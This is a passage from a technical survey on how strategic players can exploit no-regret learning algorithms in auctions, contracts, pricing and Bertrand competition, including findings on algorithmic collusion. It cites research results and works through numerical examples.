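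If both users report truthfully, the seller gets about 31 percent of total value. But each user can gain by changing its report. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value the platform allows and the other reports about 0.54, and the seller's share falls to 11 percent. The exaggerating user earns about 0.83 a round and the other 0.5, so each would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money. Nobody has proved that the agents reach these bid patterns. Kolumbus and Nisan fitted a formula to simulated bids and calculated the equilibrium from it.

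### The game among users

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes a general version of this situation, called a *meta-game*. Each user's only move is to report some private information to its agent. The agents then use these reports to play the underlying game many times, and each user's payoff is its average payoff under its true information. The question is whether each user does best by reporting truthfully when the others do.

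In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to produce. Each firm tells its agent a unit cost, and the agents learn how much to produce.

| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (true) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
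| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

When firm 1 reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more than it should at the firm's true cost. The other agent learns to produce less in response. This keeps the price higher than it would otherwise be, and firm 1 gains more from that than it loses by overproducing. Firm 1's agent could never find this strategy itself, because regret is calculated with the other agent's output held fixed.

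Firm 2 has the same incentive, and in equilibrium both report 2/5. Each then earns 28 percent less than if both had reported truthfully, while customers pay a lower price. Truthful reports are stable in this type of competition only if one firm would produce nothing anyway or both firms have zero costs.

The profit of 0.031 is firm 1's Stackelberg value, since a firm that could publicly commit to an output would also choose 1/4. Misreporting is therefore a way to commit. Firm 1 gains from the other agent's ability to respond, but it isn't exploiting that agent's learning. The same is true of the user who reports 1 instead of 0.4 in the second-price auction. A user who could commit to a high bid would win and pay nothing if the other bidder chose 0 from its equally good replies.

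Misreporting doesn't always hurt the users as a group. Kolumbus and Nisan give a small game in which both users do better than if both had reported truthfully, and a family of games resembling matching pennies in which each user earns exactly as much as under truthful reporting. All these results are proven for any no-regret algorithms, because each game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, which the agents' average play must approach. In games with more than one such equilibrium, the average play of some no-regret algorithms never settles, and the users' payoffs then depend on the algorithms.

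### Paying the other agent

A truthful first-price auction protects the seller only if users can do nothing except report their values. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) study auctions in which each user can program its agent to pay the other agent, depending on how both bid. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5, and the first agent pays the second 0.25 every time the second bids 0. Net of payments, the first user's profit rises from 0.5 to about 0.56 a round and the second user's rises from 0 to 0.25, while the seller's revenue falls from 0.5 to about 0.10.

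This is the best payment of this simple type for the first user. Simulations of 100,000 auctions with multiplicative weights match the predicted bids. With two users, every equilibrium of the game with payments leaves both users better off and the seller worse off than without payments.

In a second-price auction, the loser has no reason to prefer one losing bid to another, so a tiny payment is enough to get it to bid 0. The seller's revenue then falls to almost nothing. This works with any no-regret algorithms and any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ.

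The payments require a channel between the agents, as well as a user willing to break the platform's rules and probably the law. Misreporting is easier because the user only has to type a number into a form. A platform can remove much of the incentive to misreport by adding some randomness to a truthful auction, as in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024), so that a losing agent's choice of bid still matters.

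## What must an exploiter know, and can it compute its best play?

Researchers worked out by hand most of the exploits described so far, each for one kind of market. An exploiter in an unfamiliar game has to find its own plan, perhaps without knowing the learner's payoffs or how long the game will last.

### Steering the learner's scores

Deng and colleagues treat the exploiter's problem as choosing a path through the space of the learner's scores. A mean-based learner's next move depends almost entirely on its actions' scores, so the scores can serve as the coordinates of a point. Each move by the exploiter pushes the point in a known direction. Each learner action has a region where its score is the highest, and while the point is in that region, the learner nearly always plays that action.

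In the three-action game, Right always earns the learner 0, so the scores of Left and Mid are enough to locate the point. Each round of Top moves the point by (0.1, −1), and each round of Bottom moves it by (−1, 1). The optimizer's plan takes the point from (0, 0) to (500, −5,000), then to (0, −4,500), where it crosses from Left's region into Right's, and finally to (−4,500, 0), on the border of Mid's region.

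No route earns more than this one's 0.9 a round. The optimizer profits only by playing Bottom in Right's region, and each such round raises Mid's score by 1. It must first lower that score by playing Top, but each round of Top also raises Left's score by 0.1, which takes a tenth of a round of unprofitable Bottom to undo. Each round of Top therefore allows at most 0.9 profitable rounds of Bottom, so every two rounds of play earn at most 1.8.

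The optimizer only needs to change its strategy at the borders between regions, because replacing its steps inside a region with their average doesn't change its payoff. It can also repeat a profitable loop for as long as the game lasts. Deng and colleagues prove that, up to a vanishing amount, the best average payoff over all routes is the most that an optimizer with a fixed schedule can guarantee against every mean-based learner. They conjecture that the best plan visits each region at most once, either on a single trip or in a repeated loop. In 2019 they left open whether any procedure could always find the best plan.

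### Why the best route is hard to find

If the optimizer knows the order in which to visit the regions, finding the best contract plan is easy, and Guruganesh and colleagues do it with a linear program. But there may be far too many orders to try.

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can always find a plan that comes within cT of the best total payoff against multiplicative weights, where T is the number of rounds and c is a small positive constant. Their proof builds a game from a version of the traveling salesman problem in which each road is worth either 1 or 2.

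1. Each of the optimizer's actions is a road from one city to another. If the optimizer plays a road for about k rounds, the learner starts playing that road too.
2. The optimizer then earns the road's worth in each round by playing a road that continues from the city where it ended.
3. If the optimizer uses any city for many more than k rounds, the learner switches to an action that pays the optimizer nothing, and stays there.

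The best plan is therefore a tour that visits every city once and spends about k rounds on each road. It earns about k times the tour's total worth, so an algorithm that finds nearly optimal plans would also find nearly optimal tours, which is NP-hard.

The theorem gives learners only limited reassurance. The main version of the proof, where the learner starts with some scores already built up, rules out guaranteeing more than 1,069/1,070 of the best payoff, and an exploiter would lose little by missing the last tenth of a percent. In these games, even an arbitrary tour is worth at least half as much as the best one. The number of actions must also grow with T, though it can grow slowly, so the theorem doesn't cover a small fixed menu of bids. An earlier result in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis,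 2024) is weaker still. It covers a learner that always picks the action with the highest score, and shows only that it is hard to tell whether the optimizer can earn T or at most T − 1.

When a worker's effort leads only to success or failure, the best plan against a mean-based worker is to offer one payment for a while and then nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues find the best such plan by checking pairs of payments at which the worker is indifferent between two actions. With more possible outcomes, such a plan isn't always optimal. In an example they found by computer search, it earns at most 0.753 a round, while a more complicated plan earns at least 0.764, about 1.5 percent more.

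### When the exploiter doesn't know how long the game will last

An exploiter builds up the learner's scores and then uses them up, so it needs to know when to switch. In the earlier example of the learning worker, the best fixed payment earns the employer 1/3 a round. An employer that expects 10,000 rounds might instead pay slightly over 2/3 per success for the first 5,000 and nothing afterwards.

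| The game ends after round | Employer's average per round |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.333 |
| 7,500 | 0.389 |
| 10,000 | 0.417 |
| 12,500 | 0.333 |
| 20,000 | 0.208 |

After round 10,000 the worker has used up its surplus and stops trying. If the game lasts more than 25 percent longer than planned, the employer would have done better with the fixed payment.

Guruganesh and colleagues consider an employer who knows only that the game will last between some number of rounds and γ times that number. They show that for any ε > 0, if γ is large enough, no plan can stay a fraction ε ahead of the best fixed payment at every length in that range. The employer gets ahead only while the worker's average past pay is falling, and that average can fall only by a limited amount. Each further drop also takes time proportional to the number of rounds already played. The advantage the employer can guarantee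 is therefore at most of order 1/ln γ. For any fixed γ, some advantage remains if the employer could have gained by knowing the exact number of rounds.

The theorem covers contracts, but something similar happens with the falling reserve price. In that example the seller was 500 ahead of the Myerson revenue after 12,000 rounds, a gain of 17 percent. If the game goes on and the reserve stays at 0.25, even the buyer with value 1 switches to the lower bid. The seller remains 500 ahead, but by 120,000 rounds this is a gain of less than 2 percent. Unlike the employer, this seller never has less total revenue than the best posted price would have earned.

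Unlike the exploiter, the learner doesn't need to know when play will end, because standard algorithms can keep regret low without that information. An advertiser therefore loses little by keeping its stopping date unpredictable.

### When the exploiter doesn't know the payoffs

A seller facing a mean-based buyer doesn't need to know the buyer's values, because the schedule of free and then expensive bids works for any values. In most games the optimizer has no such plan and must learn the other player's payoffs from how that player behaves.

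Whether it can do so depends on its opponent. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who both plan for the long run. The game is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, and each player gets a private hint about which game it is. For example, a hint might reveal the game half the time and be a random draw otherwise. Each player then chooses an algorithm for the whole repeated game, and the paper studies the Nash equilibria of these choices.

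If one player knows the game for certain, there is always an equilibrium in which that player gets its Stackelberg value. The paper constructs a case in which no equilibrium gives the less informed player its Stackelberg value on average. The less informed player may still work out which game it is playing, but if it used this knowledge against the informed player, the informed player would have done better with an algorithm that revealed less.

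This seems to contradict a long line of work in which an uninformed player learns to get its Stackelberg value or more. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues explain that in those papers one of the players isn't fully rational. It might best-respond to each round separately, or follow a learning rule, without considering what its behavior reveals. An optimizer can experiment on such a player. The optimizer's ignorance of the payoffs therefore protects a learning algorithm much less than it protects an opponent who plans ahead.

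When neither player knows the game for certain, a better hint about it isn't always an advantage. In some cases the player with the worse hint can identify the game faster, so it gets its Stackelberg value and the other player doesn't.

Less is known about how much an optimizer can gain beyond these benchmarks when it knows the learner's algorithm but not its payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list this as an open question in *No Coin Left Behind*, even for zero-sum games. Guruganesh and colleagues leave a similar question open for the case where the learner is a worker with private characteristics.

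### A goalkeeper who learns

In zero-sum games, a regret guarantee limits the optimizer's excess to a vanishing amount per round, but the total excess can still grow. In a penalty kick, for example, the kicker shoots left or right and the goalkeeper dives left or right. The kicker gains 1 if the keeper dives the wrong way and loses 1 otherwise. The kicker averages 0 if either player chooses a side at random.

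Suppose the keeper uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.01, so a payoff of 1 multiplies a dive's weight by e^0.01. The kicker alternates between left and right.

1. On the first kick the two dives have equal weights, so the kicker shoots left and averages 0.
2. The keeper now leans left, diving that way with probability 0.505. The kicker shoots right and averages 0.01.
3. The right dive has now caught up, the weights are equal again, and the cycle repeats.

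The kicker earns about 50 over 10,000 kicks, and no other plan would earn it more. The 2024 paper by Assos and colleagues shows that if the keeper updated continuously, the kicker's total would depend only on its average mix of kicks and would be at most 0 in this game. Updating only between kicks lets the kicker gain at most an extra half the learning rate per kick, which is 50 in total.

A keeper who learns more slowly loses less to alternating kicks but more while learning to avoid bad options. Suppose the keeper has a third option, standing still, which always loses 1. The keeper chooses it with probability one third at first and takes time to drop it, while the kicker shoots at random. The table gives the kicker's expected total over 10,000 kicks.

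| Keeper's learning rate | Random kicks, keeper can stand still | Alternating kicks, keeper can only dive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 406 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 41 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 498 |

*No Coin Left Behind* extends this to follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. Against a learner with learning rate η, an optimizer that keeps its play fixed gains an amount of order N/η, where N is the number of learner actions that do worse than the best response to that play. An optimizer that alternates its play gains an amount of order ηT. The learner can limit both gains to order √T by setting η near 1/√T.

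Alternating play requires the learner to have two responses to the optimizer's safest strategy that are equally good overall but perform differently against some action in that strategy. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that games with random payoffs usually meet this condition. But in a game with ten actions per side, the gain their proof guarantees is less than a trillionth of ηT, so the theorem establishes how fast the gain grows without guaranteeing a useful amount.

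### Does noise protect the learner?

The kicker's alternating plan requires knowing the keeper's exact scores. Real learners often work from estimates, as when an advertising platform estimates click rates from past clicks. This noise is a minor obstacle to the larger exploits in auctions and contracts, because their leads grow in proportion to T, while random errors with finite variance usually add up to order √T. But in a zero-sum game, the errors can be as large as the gain.

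*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) finds that noise alone doesn't protect a learner that uses follow-the-regularized-leader with noisy scores and a learning rate that shrinks over time. The optimizer knows the learner's rule but never sees the noise, and it chooses all its moves in advance. With the usual learning rate, proportional to 1/√t, repeating one strategy earns the optimizer only a bounded total under typical noise, but two plans that change strategy over time can still earn on the order of √T.

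One method is alternating play, which works as long as the learner keeps reacting to small changes in its scores. If the errors add up over time, the noise in consecutive rounds must also be similar enough.

The other plan works even when the learner hardly moves, provided it settles on the wrong mix. Suppose a goal on the right is worth 2 to the kicker and a goal on the left is still worth 1. The kicker's safest strategy is to shoot left 60 percent of the time, which earns 0.2 on average whatever the keeper does. Both dives are equally good against this strategy, so when the noise is small, the keeper settles near an even split, although its safest mix is to dive left only 40 percent of the time. Against an even split, shooting right earns 0.5 on average. The keeper would adapt if the kicker suddenly shot right every time, so the kicker adds only a few extra shots to the right, and fewer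 as time goes on. There are about √T of these extra shots, and each earns a profit. The kicker must know the learning rate's schedule and have a good estimate of the keeper's average response, but it doesn't need to know how long the game will last.

Noise does protect the learner in one case, when the errors add up and the learning rate shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, for example like 1/t^(1/4). The noise eventually dominates, so the keeper dives almost always to one side and reacts little to any single kick. With the 1/t^(1/4) rate, alternating in the basic penalty game earns the kicker order √T, instead of order T^(3/4) without noise. Over a million kicks, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of about 32,000. No plan fixed in advance can earn more than order √T in that game under this kind of noise, but the result doesn't cover a kicker who watches which way the keeper has been diving.

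## Can buyers or rival sellers exploit a seller that learns its prices?

A seller's pricing algorithm is also a learner, and buyers and rival sellers may know how it learns. A returning customer can refuse fair offers for a while so that the algorithm lowers its price. A competitor can set its own prices by anticipating what the algorithm will charge in response.

### Buyers who refuse good offers

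According to *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013), a fair share of ad exchange auctions have only one bidder. In these auctions, the publisher's revenue depends entirely on the reserve price, which works like a posted price. The same advertiser may come back thousands of times a day, which gives the seller time to learn what price to set and the advertiser a reason to interfere with that learning.

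Suppose an item is worth 1 to the buyer in every round, and the seller uses a no-regret algorithm to choose among prices of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The table gives the long-run averages per round.

| Buyer's rule | Price the seller learns | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at any price below 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Buy only at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The seller has no regret in either row. In the second row, the two higher prices never made a sale, so 0.2 was the best price in hindsight. The seller's policy regret is also zero, because this buyer's rule doesn't react to past prices. A seller with a better regret bound only settles on 0.2 sooner.

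The buyer isn't exploiting the seller in the strict sense, because 0.8 is its Stackelberg value: it would earn the same from a rational seller if it could publicly commit to refusing any price above 0.2. A rational seller might not believe such a threat, but a learning seller doesn't have to, because it responds to the refusals themselves.

Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller against a different benchmark, *strategic regret*. Let p* be the price that would earn the most from a *truthful* buyer, who buys whenever the price is at most its value v. Then

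Strategic regret(T) = T × p* × Pr[v ≥ p*] − (the seller's revenue from a buyer who plays its best against the algorithm).

In the second row, the strategic regret is 0.7 a round.

### Why the buyer's patience matters

A buyer who refuses an offer gives up a purchase now in return for lower prices later, so refusing is worthwhile only if the buyer cares enough about later rounds. Amin and colleagues give the buyer a *discount factor* γ, so that a gain t rounds from now counts only γ^t as much as a gain today. An advertiser promoting a new film is impatient, for example, because ads shown long after the release are worth little. The sum T_γ = 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) measures how far ahead the buyer looks. With γ = 0.99, it is about 100 rounds in any long game. The seller values all rounds equally.

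The paper's simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1 and cuts the price by a fixed percentage after every refusal. If the buyer's value is always 1 and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the recommended cut is about one percent. Each time the buyer refuses, it loses one purchase but saves about one percent of the price in every later round. The buyer refuses until the loss from skipping a purchase outweighs the later savings, and then buys in every round. A truthful buyer would buy at the starting price in every round and pay 10,000 in total.

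| Discount factor | T_γ | Price at which the buyer starts buying | Seller's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 9,100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 | 5,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 900 |
| 1 (fully patient) | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |

This algorithm's strategic regret is at most of order T_γ√T, so it is small only if T_γ is well below √T.

The algorithm assumes that the buyer's value never changes. For a value that varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues use phases, each twice as long as the last. Each phase has two parts. The seller first tries every price for a set number of rounds, then posts the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. In the second part, the buyer has no reason to refuse a good price, because its answers there don't affect later prices. In the first part, the buyer misses a purchase each time it refuses a good price to mislead the seller. The seller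 makes this part long enough that an impatient buyer would lose more from these refusals than it could gain afterwards.

No pricing algorithm can protect the seller from a fully patient buyer, one who values future rounds as much as the current one. Amin and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, there is some buyer valuation for which the seller's strategic regret is at least T_γ/12, where γ is the buyer's discount factor and T_γ is the sum of the discount weights over T rounds. For a fully patient buyer, γ is 1 and the bound is T/12, or about 830 over 10,000 rounds. The proof reduces the repeated game to a single sale.

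1. Take any pricing algorithm. For each possible value w, work out how a buyer with that value would best play against it, and record how often this buyer gets the item and what it pays on average. Earlier rounds count for more, in line with the buyer's discounting.
2. Treat these records as a menu for a one-round sale, with one entry for each value. A buyer with value v could have played the repeated game exactly as a buyer with value w would, so nobody gains by choosing an entry meant for somebody else.
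3. No menu of this kind can collect close to the full value from every buyer. If it sold to low-value buyers at a low price, high-value buyers would choose that entry too. If it didn't, it would lose the low-value sales. For some value the seller therefore falls short by at least a fixed amount, and over the repeated game this shortfall adds up in proportion to T_γ.

The seller can still learn a patient buyer's value by posting random prices that ignore the buyer's past answers, since the buyer then has no reason to lie. But the seller can't profit from this information, because once its prices depend on the buyer's answers, the buyer will answer differently.

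### Menus, features and disguises

A seller can limit the damage by offering more than one option. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) studies a single buyer whose value for the item never changes. Suppose the seller knows that this value is between 0.5 and 1. It offers the whole item for 0.625, or half of it (or a lower tier of service) for 0.25. The buyer prefers the whole item if its value is above 0.75, so its choice roughly halves the range. The seller repeats the same two offers for many rounds and stops selling for good if the buyer ever switches between them, so a buyer who wants to mislead the seller has to take the offer it likes less every time.

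With this method, the seller's strategic regret is of order T_γ, which Zuo proves is the best possible even with menus. With a single posted price, the regret must also grow with the length of the game, T, but only like log log T. The difference is small in practice, because log log T is below 3 even at a million rounds.

Real sellers usually know something about each sale, such as the product, the date or the type of customer, and train a model that sets a price from these features. This is called *contextual pricing*. A bakery that buys milk every day might bid low on ordinary days, hoping for a lower price before a holiday, and its bids could also change what the dairy charges other customers. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) gives the seller a regret guarantee that holds whatever the buyers do, as long as each of them maximizes its own gain. Earlier guarantees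 for contextual pricing didn't cover several strategic buyers at once.

Customers who buy only once can also defeat a learning seller by hiding information. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (Ananthakrishnan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies a retailer that can use a customer's earlier purchases to guess how much the customer will pay. Suppose 40 percent of customers value an item at 2 and the rest at 1. A customer with the higher value can hide it, for example by buying a cheaper water bottle than they would like. Doing so costs the customer 0.5 and the retailer 0.2 in lost profit on the bottle.

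| Retailer's policy | High-value customers | Retailer's average earnings per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses purchase histories | Have nothing to hide | 1 |
| Always uses them | Disguise themselves | 0.92 |
| Uses them just under half the time | Don't bother with a disguise | 1.2 |

A retailer with a no-regret algorithm can end up in the second row. When every customer looks like a low-value customer, the retailer can do no better than charge 1, so it has no regret about using the histories every time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that minimizing regret earns the retailer strictly less on average than the policy in the third row, and that this policy has no policy regret. Their result requires that customers can judge from past prices how often the retailer uses its information.

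### Two sellers competing for the same shoppers

Competing sellers face a different problem, because each one's best price depends on the other's. In the simplest version of Bertrand competition, the seller with the lower price gets all the customers, and sellers with equal prices split them. Suppose shoppers buy one unit per round in total at any price up to 1, and the sellers have no costs. A monopolist would charge 1.

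Competition should push the price almost to zero. If prices move in steps of 0.01 and both sellers charge m steps, each earns m/2 steps on average, while a seller that cuts its price by one step earns m − 1. The cut is profitable whenever m is more than 2, so the competitive price is at most 0.02. Whether learning algorithms reach a price this low depends on the kind of algorithm.

| First seller | Second seller | Long-run prices |
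|---|---|---|
| Low external regret | Low external regret | Can stay high |
| Mean-based | Mean-based | Competitive |
| Low swap regret | Low swap regret | Competitive |
| Low regret of any kind | Commits to the random prices that pay it best | Up to about 0.74 of the monopoly price |

**Low external regret on both sides.** Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010, for demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, that two sellers with no regret can both keep earning high profits. An example with fixed demand is easy to check. In every round, both sellers charge the same price q, which varies at random so that

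Pr[q ≥ p] = 1/(e·p) for every p between 1/e and 1,

where e is about 2.718 and 1/e about 0.37. The price is exactly 1 in 37 percent of rounds and averages 2/e, or about 0.74. Each seller gets half of this, which is 1/e a round. If one of them had always charged some fixed p below 1, it would have won the whole market whenever q was above p. It would have earned p × 1/(e·p) = 1/e, the same as before, so neither seller has any regret.

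Each could have done much better by slightly undercutting q in every round, but external regret doesn't include that gain because the price needed changes from round to round. Swap regret includes the gain from replacing 0.8 with 0.79 and 0.6 with 0.59.

*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to every demand curve on which sales don't rise with the price, proving that each seller can get at least 1/(4e²), or about 3 percent, of the monopoly profit. In the paper's calculations for several standard demand curves, the best such pattern gave each seller about 1/e of the monopoly profit, as in the example. These results show that some pair of no-regret algorithms can keep prices high, but not that common algorithms do.

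High prices are also harder to sustain in some markets than in others. In the pricing example with a Nash price of 0.4, where a lower price attracts only some of the rival's customers, all the patterns of this kind that Bichler and colleagues found stayed near 0.4. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) study *logit demand*, in which the sellers' market shares also shift smoothly as their prices move apart. If shoppers have to buy from one of the two sellers, some no-regret algorithms can sustain prices as high as the sellers like.

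High prices are much harder to sustain when more sellers have low regret. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove that with M low-regret sellers in a market, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever any other sellers do. This limit is 0.74 for two low-regret sellers, 0.41 for three, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five.

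Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that two mean-based sellers end up at competitive prices. A seller charging 1 makes sales only when the rival also charges 1, and then gets only half the market. Some lower price would therefore have earned more over past rounds, so both sellers stop charging 1. The highest price in use is then 0.99, which both sellers drop for the same reason, and this continues until prices reach 0.02.

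The proof bounds the number of rounds this takes, but even with 20 possible prices the bound has more than 70 digits. In simulations with 21 prices and the demand from the earlier pricing example, Bichler and colleagues found that multiplicative weights settled near the Nash price almost immediately. A mean-based version of EXP3, which receives only its own profit as feedback, took noticeably longer.

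Maiti and colleagues prove that when two competing sellers both have low swap regret, each one's profit is at most what it would earn by selling to the whole market at one price step above cost. A seller charging the highest price in use wins ties at best, and it would have earned more in those rounds with a lower price. A seller with low swap regret must therefore rarely charge that price, and the same argument then applies to the next price down. With only two sellers, both need low swap regret for this bound to hold. With three or more, two such sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost, whatever the others do.

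Nisan and Zerah find a weaker condition that covers both mean-based and low-swap-regret sellers. A learner is *domination-avoiding* if it almost never charges a price when some other single price would have earned more in nearly every round so far. Under logit demand, any two such sellers end up within two price steps of the competitive price, even if they use different algorithms. Multiplicative weights with a learning rate that shrinks over time isn't mean-based, but it is domination-avoiding.

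### A rival that picks random prices

In the fourth case, only one seller needs to be a learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suppose that the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the second draws its price at random from a fixed distribution every round, regardless of what the first does.

If the rival draws its price q from the distribution above, then Pr[q ≥ p] = 1/(e·p) for p between 1/e and 1. The learner earns p × 1/(e·p) = 1/e on average at any price from 1/e up to just under 1, so it has no reason to prefer one of these prices. Suppose it settles just under 1.

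- The rival charges exactly 1 in a share 1/e of the rounds. The learner wins those rounds and earns about 1/e a round on average.
- The rival wins all the other rounds. Its price averages 2/e overall, and the rounds in which it charges 1 contribute 1/e to this, so it earns the remaining 1/e.
- Shoppers pay 2/e a round, or about 0.74 of the monopoly price.

If the learner settled on a price of 1/e instead, it would win every round and the rival would earn nothing. The rival can prevent this by charging 1 slightly more often. If it charges 1 in an extra share ε of the rounds and draws from the distribution otherwise, the learner earns (1 − ε)/e + ε·p at a price of p. The learner's earnings then rise with its price, up to just below 1.

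The learner may respond slowly, because the difference between prices is small. With ε = 0.1, a hundred possible prices and multiplicative weights, the regret bound from the first section guarantees that the learner's price averages at least about 0.95 over a million rounds, but only 0.56 over 10,000 rounds.

Numerical results from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree with the example. They computed the rival's best distribution on grids of up to 200 prices and found that each seller earns about (k − 1)/(e·k), where k is the number of prices. At k = 100, each seller earns 0.364, so shoppers pay 0.73. Every price from 0.36 to 0.98 is then equally good for the learner, as in the smooth version. Finding an exact formula for the best distribution on a grid remains an open problem.

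The smooth version also allows a short proof that no other distribution would earn the rival more. Let L be the learner's average earnings at its best price.

1. No price earns the learner more than L, so Pr[q > p] is at most L/p for every p.
2. Shoppers pay the lower of the two prices. By step 1, this averages at most L + L × ln(1/L).
3. The learner gets L of this, so the rival gets at most L × ln(1/L). This is largest when L is 1/e, and it then equals 1/e.

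So 1/e is the rival's Stackelberg value.

A less skillful rival also keeps prices well above the competitive level. The table compares per-round averages for three kinds of rival in the smooth version.

| Rival's behavior | Learner's price | Learner earns | Rival earns | Shoppers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws any price from 0 to 1 with equal chances | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Draws from the best distribution | Just under 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
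| Agrees with the learner to charge 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay far above the competitive level whenever the rival earns at least as much as it would by choosing every price with equal probability. The constants in their theorems are much smaller than the numbers here. They also prove that the rival can't profit unless the learner does too. If the rival's profit averages c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and won at least half the market in each of those rounds, so its no-regret guarantee gives it an average profit of at least c²/8, minus an amount that shrinks to zero over time.

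### Who is exploited?

In this example, both sellers gain at the shoppers' expense, each earning 0.37 a round instead of almost nothing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe the rival as "implicitly cooperating" with the learner. If the learner has low swap regret, the arrangement is stable because neither seller could gain more than slightly by switching to any other algorithm.

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for schemes in which sellers reward each other for high prices and punish undercutting. The rival here can't punish undercutting, since its prices don't depend on the learner's. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that a definition based on threats may be too narrow. Bichler and colleagues mention Hartline's competing view that some high-price outcomes are better described as one firm's failure to compete.

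That description fits the rival fairly well. The learner charges just under 1 in every round, so the rival could undercut it and earn almost 1 a round. The rival's external regret is therefore about 0.63 a round. It doesn't undercut because the learner would then lower its own price. Because of this regret, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that an audit of both sellers' swap regret would catch the rival, even though the learner would pass.

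In this simple market, the rival can't exploit a mean-based learner either. Charging a price p when shoppers will pay up to 1 is equivalent to bidding 1 − p in a first-price auction for an item worth 1, so Rubinstein and Zhao's theorem about such auctions applies as long as the learner's cost is fixed and publicly known.

But a rival can exploit the learner if the learner's costs vary and only the learner sees them. Suppose that shoppers will pay up to 4, the only possible prices are 3.5 and 4, and ties go to the learner. The rival's unit cost is 3, and the learner's is 0 or 2 with equal probability in each round. These payoffs are exactly the same as in the earlier auction, where a rival taught the learner to bid low. The rival can use the same schedule, with a price of 4 in place of a bid of 0 and 3.5 in place of a bid of 0.5, and again earn 43 percent more than its Stackelberg value.

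### Algorithms that learn to punish

The best-known experiments on pricing algorithms used a different kind of learner. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues let pairs of *Q-learning* agents set prices against each other under logit demand. A Q-learning agent estimates the long-run value of each price, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous round. Nobody programmed these agents to cooperate, but they typically captured about 70 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. When one seller cut its price, the other responded with a cut, and both then slowly raised their prices again.

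Nisan and Zerah attribute these high prices to foresight. An agent that counts future profit can learn that a price cut leads to a price war, so it avoids the cut even when cutting would raise its immediate profit. A domination-avoiding agent can't do this, because it drops any price that keeps earning less than another in the same round. Remembering the last round is not enough to produce high prices. A domination-avoiding algorithm that runs a separate copy for each combination of last round's prices is still domination-avoiding, so two of them still reach the competitive price.

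High prices can also arise by accident. Bichler and colleagues tested four common bandit algorithms in five two-seller markets, running each combination ten times for 250,000 rounds. Prices ended clearly above the competitive level only when both sellers used *UCB*, which always chooses the price with the most optimistic profit estimate. UCB makes few random choices, so two copies tend to try the same prices at the same time and never get data on what undercutting would earn. Even then, results varied widely between runs, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When sellers used different algorithms, prices almost always ended near the Nash price, even for combinations that no convergence theorem covers. Most of the tested algorithms aren't known to be mean-based, and the version of EXP3 in the main experiments is not mean-based.

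These simulations suggest that a mixture of algorithms protects shoppers, but *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It studies sellers that use a simpler method than any of the bandit algorithms. They estimate a demand curve from their own data and then charge the price that looks best. Earlier work had found high prices from such methods only when something linked the sellers, such as running their price experiments at the same time. In this paper the sellers experiment independently but use wrong demand models, and their prices still start to move together and end up above the competitive level without any threats.

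## Do the guarantees survive budgets and return targets?

The regret guarantees in the earlier sections let an agent treat each auction as a separate decision. An advertiser with a budget can't do that, because money spent in one auction isn't available for later ones. Most autobidders work under some limit that links auctions in this way. *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* reports that the overwhelming majority of advertisers use autobidders that maximize total value while keeping it above a set multiple of total spending. This multiple is the *return on investment* (ROI) target. Other advertisers set a budget for the whole campaign.

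### Pacing

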